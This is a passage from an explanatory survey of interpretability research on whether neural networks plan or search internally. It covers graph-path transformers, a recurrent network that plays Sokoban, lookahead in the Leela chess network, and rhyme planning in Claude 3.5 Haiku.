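The rule doesn't guarantee a shortest path. Suppose a five-layer transformer, with L = 5, starts at S and considers nodes in alphabetical order:

```
S → A → B → C → D → G
S → E → G
```

A is four links from the goal and E is one, so both are within range. The transformer goes to A because A comes first, and it takes five links to reach a goal that was two links away. Ma and Sojoudi give a separate efficiency bound for a stronger rule that chooses the next node closest to the goal.

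The lookahead theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, as does Merrill and Sabharwal's result on connectivity. It applies to a transformer where every position can attend to every other. Ma and Sojoudi proved that training can produce depth-first search, but only for the two-layer version without the extra lookahead. For that proof, they fixed the first layer and part of the second by hand and chose the training data carefully.

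### When training produces a shortcut instead

In the connectivity networks of Ye and colleagues, training on paths too long for the networks to follow strengthened a rule that treats any two nodes that each have many links as connected. The researchers also proved that, if no weights are negative, L layers of their simplified transformer can connect nodes up to 3^L links apart and no further. In the first layer, a node can match with another whose neighbourhood overlaps its own. That node may be two links away, and copying its neighbours extends the reach to three. Each further layer triples the reach, so two layers can handle nine links.

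Suppose a training graph contains two nodes joined only by a path of 12 links. A two-layer network can't trace the path, but the correct answer is "connected". Training therefore rewards the link-counting rule, which doesn't need to find a path. Training on graphs made of separate parts penalizes the rule, because it calls nodes connected when no path joins them. Whether training favors the rule overall depends on how many of the training graphs have paths too long for the network to trace.

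This suggests the simple remedy of removing those graphs from the training data. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained without them could handle graphs of two separate ten-node chains, which the same design had failed on before. Adding layers without changing the data had not helped. Leaving in a few overlong graphs did no harm, but removing too many graphs did. A one-layer network trained only on paths of up to two links didn't generalise to longer ones.

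In some graphs, a network can always tell whether a path exists without searching for it. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained each network on a single graph that it never saw as a whole. Each example contained only two nodes and whether a path leads from the first to the second. In a grid whose links all point right or up, a path exists exactly when neither coordinate decreases. For example, the node at (1, 2) leads to (3, 2) but not to (3, 1). A network that learns suitable coordinates can answer by comparing them instead of following links.

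As Roy and Saparov had expected, transformers learned such grids well, especially those with few dimensions. The transformers struggled with graphs made of many separate chains, which have no such simple coordinates. Larger models did better on grids but showed no comparable improvement on chains. A high score on a grid is therefore poor evidence that a network traces paths.

A similar shortcut can even find shortest paths. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers on graphs of up to ten nodes, listed in the input. One reached 99.42% accuracy on new graphs. In the first layer, the distances between the representations of links correlated with their distances in a spectral embedding, a set of coordinates that places closely connected links near each other. In the second layer, some attention heads picked out the links at the current node and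 at the goal. The researchers found no sign of the standard algorithms, which build shortest paths out of shorter ones.

Cohen and colleagues inferred that the network repeatedly takes the link closest to the goal in this space. They wrote a program that does this, and it scored 99.32%. Nearly equal scores don't prove that the network uses the same rule, but the program shows that in graphs this small, moving toward the goal almost always finds a shortest path if the distances reflect how the graph is connected.

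### Whether computing every reachable set is search

Path merging is harder to classify. One can argue that the network works out which nodes lead to which and then looks up the answer, rather than searching, because it never tries a route and rejects it. It computes sets for all the nodes at once, and the same sets would work for any goal. The sets also don't record route lengths, so they can't show which of two successful routes is better.

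The opposing argument is that parallel search is still search. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, also extends every route one step at a time without committing to any of them. In path merging, the candidates are the start's neighbours, the predicted consequences are the sets of nodes reachable from each neighbour, and the evaluation is a check for whether a set contains the goal. The network does all this at run time, for a graph that was not in its training data.

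The second argument fits the definition of runtime search better, because the definition doesn't require a network to consider candidates one at a time. But the argument assumes that the network chooses by checking the neighbours' sets, which the reconstruction does not establish. Even if it does choose this way, the network would be searching for any route to the goal rather than the best one. Saparov and colleagues accepted any route as correct, so training did not favour shorter ones.

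A pattern that resembles breadth-first search is not enough to show that a network searches at run time. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) re-examined Coconut, a language model that reasons in activations instead of written words. Earlier researchers saw Coconut assign probability to several possible paths and then narrow them down, which they interpreted as breadth-first search. However, control models without the supposed mechanism showed the same patterns or reversed ones.

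An intervention would be more informative. A tester could use a graph with two routes from the start to the goal and remove the goal from the reachable set of the neighbour the network chose. If the network chooses between neighbours by checking their reachable sets, it should switch to the other route. It should not switch if the tester instead removes a node that lies on neither route.

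## Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

Unlike a path-finding transformer, which solves one graph problem and stops, a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban has to make dozens of moves in a row, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers became interested in one such network because it solves more levels when it processes the opening position several times before its first move, and they have worked out much of how it builds its plans.

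### A game where mistakes are permanent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. In this level A marks the player, B a box and T a target:

```
##########
#...######
#.ABT..BT#
#...######
#...######
##########
```

If the player pushes the nearer box to the right, it lands on a target but blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the other box. The solution is to push the nearer box down, walk through the corridor, push the far box onto its target, and then come back for the first one. A player that follows a rule such as "push a box onto a target whenever possible" loses the level on the first move. A player can avoid this mistake by working out what the push would block.

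In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on 900,000 four-box Sokoban levels. They gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. The network took the board as input, output moves and received rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels. It solved 99% of new levels from the same source, while three designs with built-in structure for planning solved between 56% and 84%.

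The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation per square of the board. Each layer updates a square's activations using a summary of the whole board and the 3 × 3 patch around that square, with the same patch weights for every square. The network runs all three layers three times per move, and each pass is called a tick. Its activations carry over from one move to the next.

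### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues replaced the network's first moves with up to ten actions that did nothing. The board stayed the same while the network kept updating its activations. The network then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, which are levels a weaker network had failed ten times. A simpler recurrent network didn't improve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a copy of the network and measured a gain of 4.7% with six of these "thinking steps". Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, report the same gain with ten.

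*Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the copied network, calls this effect "highly suggestive of planning". The gain is evidence against a fixed rule, but even tracing a single route takes time in this network, because most information moves only one square per layer. The extra steps might also just let the activations settle at the start of a level.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They looked for a network that generalises to new levels, learns from relatively few examples and makes good use of extra time. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. A definition based on run-time search excludes such a network if it answers without comparing options.

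Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made the time test more specific by building levels like the one above with corridors of different lengths. The network needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor, two steps for ten squares and three for fourteen. One would expect this if the network works backward from the far end of the corridor to the entrance, but it could do that by following a single line of moves.

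The copied network also made fewer premature pushes when it had more time. In levels that it solved only when given six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early without them. The number of thinking steps a level required was only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. If the network searches, it probably does so differently from A*.

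### Reading a plan square by square

Bush and colleagues then looked inside a network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if the plans influence its actions. These conditions are slightly weaker than those for runtime search, because an agent could meet them by repeatedly repairing one plan without comparing two.

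They guessed that the network stores its plan on the squares of the board. For each square, they defined two concepts:

- the direction of the agent's next step onto that square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each concept can also have the value "never". At the start of the level above, the second concept should be "down" for the nearer box's square, "right" for the far box's square and "never" for the empty squares in the corridor.

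Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these values from the 32 activations at a single square or from those in a 3 × 3 patch. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on the raw board. The table gives F1 scores for the second layer, averaged over the five possible values so that the many "never" squares don't dominate.

| Concept | Network, one square | Raw board, one square | Network, 3 × 3 patch | Raw board, 3 × 3 patch |
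|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

A larger patch helps the raw-board probes much more than the others, which suggests that the network stores the plan for a square at that square. The raw-board baseline is weak, since a probe that is given only nine squares can't trace a route across the board.

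The plans also improve as the network runs. Bush and colleagues gave the network five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, in each of 1,000 levels and applied the probes after each tick. The probes' predictions became more accurate over those ticks. During training, the network began to benefit from thinking steps around the time its activations began to represent these concepts well.

In individual levels, the planned routes grow from tick to tick, several at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets until they meet. In some levels, the network first plans to push a box through a corridor even though the agent can't get behind the box to do so, then replaces this route with a longer one. In others, it first plans to push two boxes to the same target, then redirects one.

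The researchers also added and removed walls during play. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found another route in all five levels they show. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the network switched to it in three of five levels and kept the longer route in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some plans as complete and stop looking for better ones. These examples are handmade, so they show that the network can change its plan but not how often it does.

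### Steering onto the longer route

To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without interference, the agent took the short route. They then steered the network by adding probe vectors to its activations at chosen squares. They added the vector for "never" on the short route and, on the first square of the long route, the vector for the direction that leads along it. An attempt counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. The table compares the results with those from random vectors of similar length, using five sets of each kind. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

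| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The box result in the last layer is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never produced it. The 98.8% for the agent's path is weaker evidence than it looks, because random vectors also worked in 27.8% of levels on average. The spread was so large that at least one of the five random sets must have worked in more than half of the levels. In some cases, almost any disturbance on the short path may be enough to divert the agent.

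Another experiment comes closer to testing lookahead. Bush and colleagues took 200 corridor levels that the network never solved without thinking steps. At the corridor entrance, they added the vector for the agent stepping into the corridor, which the network would represent after planning back from the far end. When they made this edit in the second layer, the network solved most of the levels without thinking steps. The edit concerned only the agent's path, but the network also changed what it did with the nearby box.

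### Long plans and pacing

In a 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes on much harder levels. A probe for the direction of box pushes predicted at least 90% of moves 50 steps before they happened. When they edited the activations to send a box another way, the agent pushed it that way in 49.3% of cases on average. The rate was 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if the edit worked for any alternative direction that didn't obviously trap the box.

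They also noticed that the agent often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every move costs it reward. They call this pacing and argue that it gives the network more time to plan. Several results support this:

- Most of the circles began in the first five moves, when a mistake is most costly.
- Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels.
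- The plan's F1 score rose by 0.96 points per move during circles and by 0.60 points at comparable times outside them.

In another training run, the researchers penalized standing still less than walking, and the agent replaced many of its circling moves with waiting. This makes it unlikely that most of the circles are accidents. But the researchers could not tell from the activations whether the agent was circling, so the network may have no explicit signal that its plan is unfinished.

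A network may contain a readable long plan without planning over time. One network without recurrence can't use thinking steps, because it computes everything afresh on each move. A probe still predicted about 80% of the network's box pushes 50 steps ahead, and the plan improved from layer to layer instead of from move to move.

Taufeeque and colleagues found no values assigned to individual plans and no mechanism for choosing between plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search at run time.

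### Path channels

The 2025 paper partly changes that conclusion. Taufeeque and colleagues could read the plan directly from single channels, without probes. They identified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Some channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead and others hold later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions.

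To test these labels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier moves but let the network recompute the channels from the board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels.

The researchers then examined the kernels, the small grids of weights through which one channel affects another. Some kernels extend a path forward by one square and others extend it backward. In this simplified example, ">" marks an active square in a "box right" channel:

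```
Board              B . . . . T
At first           > . . . > .
After one update   > > . > > .
After two updates  > > > > > .
```

Other kernels let a path turn, but they are weaker, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels carry back along the path. The failed stretch then fades and another branch can grow from an earlier square, which works as a form of backtracking.

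In one level, the path from the target ran into a wall and then retreated in this way. When the researchers made the activations at that wall positive, the network kept the failed path and tried to connect the route through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, when a planned square had faded next to one with a negative activation. The edit stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for the next few moves, where negative activations also have other functions, such as choosing between directions.

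The same square can belong to several possible paths, so the channels for the next few moves inhibit each other. The direction with the strongest activation suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

This account also explains why the network, which trained on 10 × 10 boards, can fail on much larger ones. Its paths fade there after 10 to 15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update its activations by 1.2, the network solved a 40 × 40 level it had previously failed to solve. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix, 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.) They also had to replace the final part of the network, which accepts only one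 board size, with a probe that reads the next move. On a family of zigzag levels, the repair raised the largest solvable size only from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25.

### Which parts of search the network has

There is good evidence that the network generates candidates. Both routes in the two-route level were active at the same time, and cutting the connections between them kept both active. Most candidates are pieces of routes rather than complete sequences of moves, which fits the argument in *Searching for Search* that a search need not contain complete plans.

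The network also predicts some of the consequences of a push. The kernels place the next activation where the push would move the box, and walls stop the path. This amounts to part of a world model, but nobody has shown that the network represents whole future boards, and it handles interactions between boxes unreliably. In one simple level from the 2024 paper, the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target.

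The evidence for pruning is strong because the researchers identified the weights responsible and blocked the effect. The evidence for evaluation is less clear. To test how the network chooses between two routes, Taufeeque and colleagues started it with both partly drawn in its activations. One route was 13 squares long and the other seven. The network chose the longer route when each needed two more squares to reach the target. It chose the shorter route when the longer one needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two.

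The network therefore favours whichever route connects first with a strong activation, rather than comparing lengths. This is usually the shorter route because paths grow at a limited speed. Breadth-first search also finds shortest paths by reaching the goal along them first, so this can be a legitimate way of choosing. But the network stops choosing once it has settled on a route, which could explain why it sometimes failed to use a shortcut that opened later. It searches for a workable plan, with a bias toward short ones, but doesn't reliably find the best one.

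Taufeeque and colleagues also call the network an example of the learned optimisers that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, which must have an explicit objective. The path activations act somewhat like scores, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But they don't include the penalty for each move that was used in training, so the network's preference for short routes comes only from how the race works. Whether this counts as an explicit objective is debatable.

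The account also doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the channels.

### From Sokoban to other networks

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different starting weights and found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in those too. The method is therefore not specific to one training run, although all five networks have the same design and play the same game.

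That design suits the game unusually well. A push moves a box by one square, and a 3 × 3 kernel connects each square to its neighbours. The network applies the same weights everywhere, so once it has learned to extend a path in one place, it can do so across the whole board. Running the layers repeatedly lets it continue the path. The boxes and targets are also obvious places to start planning from. A transformer has no built-in grid of this kind.

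Bush and colleagues also found some evidence of planning in a network without recurrence, and preliminary signs of it in a small version of Pac-Man, another grid game. They leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. The Sokoban results show that training on reward alone can produce much of a search procedure, but not how often this happens.

The methods also depend on the grid. Bush and colleagues knew where to look because each activation corresponds to a position on the board, and they could guess that a plan would consist of directions for squares. Someone studying a language model has to guess both where it would store a plan and what the plan would consist of.

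## Lookahead in a chess network

In February 2024, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a neural network could play chess at grandmaster level against people online without a search program. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), they took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, a simple program runs the transformer once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

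In the paper's original title, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, "without search" means only that no outside program explores continuations during play. Stockfish searched extensively to produce the training data, which is why the later title refers to amortised planning. Neither title indicates whether the transformer learned to look ahead within its layers.

The network reached an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 2895 in fast games against people. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, about as many as the chess program AlphaZero solved with tree search. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so a lookup table can't explain the result. But a network with good enough heuristics for judging moves could still have achieved it without searching.

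The transformer received only the current position as input, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and draw the game. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning. The training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, so the transformer wasn't trained to prefer a mate in three moves to a mate in five, and it could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. The researchers worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the transformer's top five moves when all five seemed certain to win.

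These weaknesses are little evidence about lookahead, because a network that searched would have had the same inputs and training data. The occasional tactical mistakes that a chess master noticed are more relevant. They may partly explain why the transformer's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues also point out that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

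Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in smaller networks while keeping the number of parameters the same. The two-layer network solved 55% of puzzles and the four-layer network solved 41%, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers all solved about 80%. Extra layers should help a network that looks ahead step by step, but they also let a network build more complicated heuristics, so telling the two apart required examining a network's internal computations.

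### Puzzles that fool a weaker network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this with a network of about the same strength in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network comes from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a chess program that combines tree search with a transformer. They removed the tree search and studied the policy network, which takes a position and gives every legal move a probability in a single forward pass.

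The network has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations in every layer. A move's final score depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The researchers guessed that the network would also represent future moves in the activations at those moves' squares.

The paper counts each player's turn as one move. In one of its puzzles, White wins by first moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply, the second move, is to capture the knight with a pawn. On the third move, White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the activations at h4 should affect whether it moves the knight to g6, even though nothing happens on h4 until two moves later.

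Good heuristics are enough in many chess positions, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions that heuristics alone probably can't solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded any that a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, could solve. They also required Leela to give each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%, and the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

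For each puzzle, they then looked for a small edit that ruins the winning move for a reason the smaller network misses:

1. Generate a few hundred edited boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece to an empty square.
2. Keep the edits that reduce Leela's probability for the original best move to less than 10%.
3. Discard those that also make the move look clearly worse to the smaller network. These often have an obvious effect, such as a new pawn that attacks the square where the piece would land.
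4. Discard those that significantly improve the player's position, since they may just make some other move extremely good.
5. Use the remaining edit that changes the smaller network's move probabilities the least.

This procedure controls for the heuristics that the smaller network has learned, but not for better ones that only a network almost 300 times larger could learn.

### The square of the third move

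Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on both boards, then patched activations from the edited board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move. For a probability p,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A fall of 1.88 in log odds multiplies the odds by e^(−1.88), or about 0.15. This lowers a probability of 50% to 13% and a probability of 90% to 58%.

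Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. For a demanding comparison, the researchers excluded the edited square and the squares where the first and third moves land, then took the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

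The researchers chose edits that change Leela's answer, so patching was bound to have a large effect somewhere, but the location of the effect is informative. In early layers the effect was largest at the edited square, in middle layers at the third move's square, and in late layers at the first move's square. In the example, the researchers edited h6, so the important information went from h6 to h4 and then to g6. One would expect this order if the network works out whether the rook move to h4 will succeed and uses the result to judge the knight move.

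The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but suggest the replies may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter.

### Attention between present and future moves

The researchers next looked for the components that move this information. One attention head in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. Its attention weights form a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square.

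Setting this entry to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, which would reduce a probability of 50% to less than 18%. That is a large effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention entries. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. But in most puzzles zeroing the one entry had a smaller effect than this, so the network probably has other ways to pass on the information.

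Other heads seem to help predict what a future move would achieve. In 78 of the network's 360 heads, attention follows the way a particular piece moves. A "rook head", for example, connects squares that a rook could move between. The network could use such heads to compute what a rook on h4 would attack before the rook moves there.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues took puzzles that continue after the third move and blocked the information leaving that move's destination square, but only in heads for the type of piece that lands there. They kept the connection to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other types of piece or blocking a random square had little effect. This is the best evidence that the network predicts consequences, because a rule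 about what the pieces attack now wouldn't use information about what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move's square. It gives every square y a score:

score(y) = (Uh_y) · (Vh_t) + c

Here h_y is the list of activations at square y, h_t is the list at the square where the first move lands, and training sets the matrices U and V and the number c. The probe picked the right square 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. A network that had memorised common combinations might also associate a sacrifice with its usual follow-up, so this accuracy alone would not show lookahead.

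Jenner and colleagues found similar results for Leela's estimate of who is winning, which comes from the same layers as its move probabilities.

### One line in selected puzzles

The 22,500 puzzles are only 2.5% of the original set, and many of them involve sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the 22,500, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. This is usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, where setting the single entry in L12H12 to zero mattered less than setting all the others to zero. The results therefore don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games.

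The experiments also covered only puzzles that Leela solves, because the researchers needed to know which future moves to look for. When Leela fails a puzzle, it could be evaluating any of many wrong lines.

Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead along a single line, and they did not test whether it compares lines. They identified some components that carry information between squares, but did not recover an algorithm that would predict the network's move in a new position. Researchers have recovered algorithms of this kind from small path-finding transformers.

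### Fifth and seventh moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network on longer lines. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better on this network than on a random one. The paper describes this as looking up to seven moves ahead, but the count includes both players' turns and the move being chosen, so the seventh move is the player's fourth.

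How much a future move matters depends on where the two moves before it land. The table shows this for three successive moves, by the player, the opponent and the player again.

| Where the three moves land | What happens | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, then the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
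| A, C, C | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures the piece that moved | Weak |

The same order holds when the last of the three is the player's second or third move, and to some extent when it is the fourth. In some puzzles, head L12H12 also carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. Cruz concludes that the network uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances instead of learning separate rules for each distance.

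However, head L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't. It isn't obvious why a general procedure for working out consequences would need different heads for these cases. Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

### Does the network compare lines?

Cruz also tested positions where Leela gives each of two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30%. Each move had to lead to a clear reply and a clear follow-up. Cruz excluded checkmates and required the important squares in the two lines to be different. Of about four million puzzles, 609 met all the conditions.

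The edits for these puzzles spoil both lines. Patching the square where B lands made the network more likely to play A. More importantly, patching the square where B's follow-up lands often did too, and the same was true with A and B reversed.

Part of A's rise comes from how the network turns its scores into probabilities. These must add up to 100%, so a lower score for B makes A more likely. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45% and all other moves share 10%. If B's score falls by 1, B drops to 23% and A rises to 63%, although A's own score hasn't changed. The rise in A therefore doesn't show that the layers compare the two lines. Cruz found that L12H12 handles them separately in these puzzles.

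But a network can search without comparing lines before the output. If it scores each first move by where that move would lead, it compares the moves when it chooses the highest score. A chess program can likewise evaluate each move separately and compare only the results. Cruz's experiment tests more directly than the earlier study whether what would follow a rejected move affects the choice.

The result is only moderate evidence of search. The effects were small and varied between types of puzzle, and each group Cruz reports has 36 to 111 puzzles. Because every edit spoils both lines, the activations at one square may also carry information about the other line. A cleaner experiment would improve only the rejected line, like shortening the lower route in the maze.

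A chess search also has to compare the opponent's possible replies, since a move that wins against one reply may lose to another. Both studies selected puzzles with one clear reply, so they can't show whether the network compares replies. At most, they show a shallow search over the player's own moves, with the opponent's replies largely given.

### Correct moves that disappear

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela often looks far enough ahead even in puzzles that it fails.

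They adapted the logit lens, a method that shows what a network would output if it stopped at an earlier layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the remaining activations to the part of Leela that produces move probabilities. This gives a full set of move probabilities after each layer. Play based on these probabilities improves with depth, from an Elo rating of about 1000 in the middle layers to 2268 for the full network.

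In one puzzle, Black wins by capturing on g4 with a rook, which gives up the rook but gains more material afterwards. The table shows how the network's preferences change across its layers, which are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Layer after which the answer is read | Rook takes on g4 (correct) | Rook to f1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 71.7% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 88.0% | 2.0% |
| 13 | 61.0% | 16.9% |
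| 14 (final output) | 12.1% | 40.4% |

The network plays the rook to f1, although it ranked the capture highest from layer 4 to layer 13. Sandmann and colleagues call such cases forgotten puzzles. Using selection rules similar to those in the original study, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. They included only puzzles where Leela finds the rest of the solution after being given the first move.

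A correct answer in a middle layer doesn't by itself show lookahead. The early layers often favour captures, and about 78% of the correct moves in these puzzles are captures. In another forgotten puzzle, the winning queen sacrifice already had a probability of 63% after the first layer, and one layer is hardly enough to work out the consequences. A puzzle also counts as forgotten if any layer before the last favours the right move, so there are many chances for a crude preference to match it.

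Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier lookahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important in the middle layers, though the effects were somewhat smaller. Setting the single entry in L12H12 to zero again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe found the third move's square up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. So the network represents the winning line in many of these puzzles, and this makes the correct move more likely, even though the network still gives another move a higher probability.

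### Steering against caution

Leela may reject the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles because they often involve sacrifices. About 87% of these puzzles require a sacrifice, while the move Leela plays instead is usually a quiet one. In 63% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so the MLP that follows must displace it.

To test whether caution is responsible, the researchers used formulas from an old version of Stockfish that measure properties such as king safety and the threats each side faces. They found the direction in Leela's activations that makes it prefer moves that reduce the opponent's threats, then steered layer 13 the opposite way. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

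On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same intervention led Leela to solve 519 that it had failed before and to fail 129 that it had solved. Steering in random directions helped much less. This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves causes many of the errors. It is weaker evidence that steering lets the network play answers it had already worked out, because steering also led it to solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved. When most solutions are sacrifices, making a network more aggressive will help even where it hasn't found the winning line.

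The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause. Leela's policy network learns to match the results of the full program's tree search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. The network probably learned caution from ordinary games, where it usually helps, and also applies it to unusual positions where caution is a mistake.

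### Testing the failures

A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that lookahead was absent. A test that measures accuracy at each depth of required lookahead can underestimate how far a network looks ahead, because it counts only results that reach the output. On problems the network fails, a tester who can see its activations should read its answer after each layer and repeat the probes and interventions. If the correct line is present and affects the answer, the failure lies in how the network uses that line.

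A less informative test compares Leela's evaluations of two positions, one after its own move and one after the correct move. Leela rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of the forgotten puzzles. But the first move has already been made in both positions, so evaluating them requires less lookahead than solving the original puzzle.

Testers also need a control for middle layers that get the right answer by luck. They could pair each puzzle with an edited board where the same sacrifice looks just as attractive but fails because of a later reply. If the middle layers favour the sacrifice only where it works, the network has probably evaluated the moves that follow, but if they favour it on both boards, they probably favour sacrifices in general.

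## How far language models plan ahead of the text they write

A language model writes one token at a time, but it can still choose an ending early and write toward it. It can also produce a good ending by writing until the ending is due and then picking something that fits, which researchers call improvising. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the second line must end with a particular sound, while the words before it are largely free.

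### A rhyme chosen at the line break

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To study how Haiku produced this line, they used a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLPs using a much larger set of features, 30 million in this case. Only a few features are active at a time, so many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound.

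Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers then edited these features:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit".
- When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", Haiku tended to end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme.
- When they added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases.
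- The "green" edit worked only at the line break and had no effect at other positions.

The edits also changed the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led Haiku to write "like". Without "rabbit", the line took a different form.

This is one of the few results that show a language model representing several candidates before it chooses. When the preferred word was suppressed, Haiku used the runner-up. A search over several lines would produce this result, but so would any ranked list, whatever rule produced the ranking. Haiku could have ranked "rabbit" first just because rabbits go with carrots, and the experiment doesn't show that it worked out how a line ending in each word might go. Haiku also kept "green" when researchers added that feature by hand, even though the word didn't rhyme, but adding it this way may have bypassed a step that would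 normally reject it.

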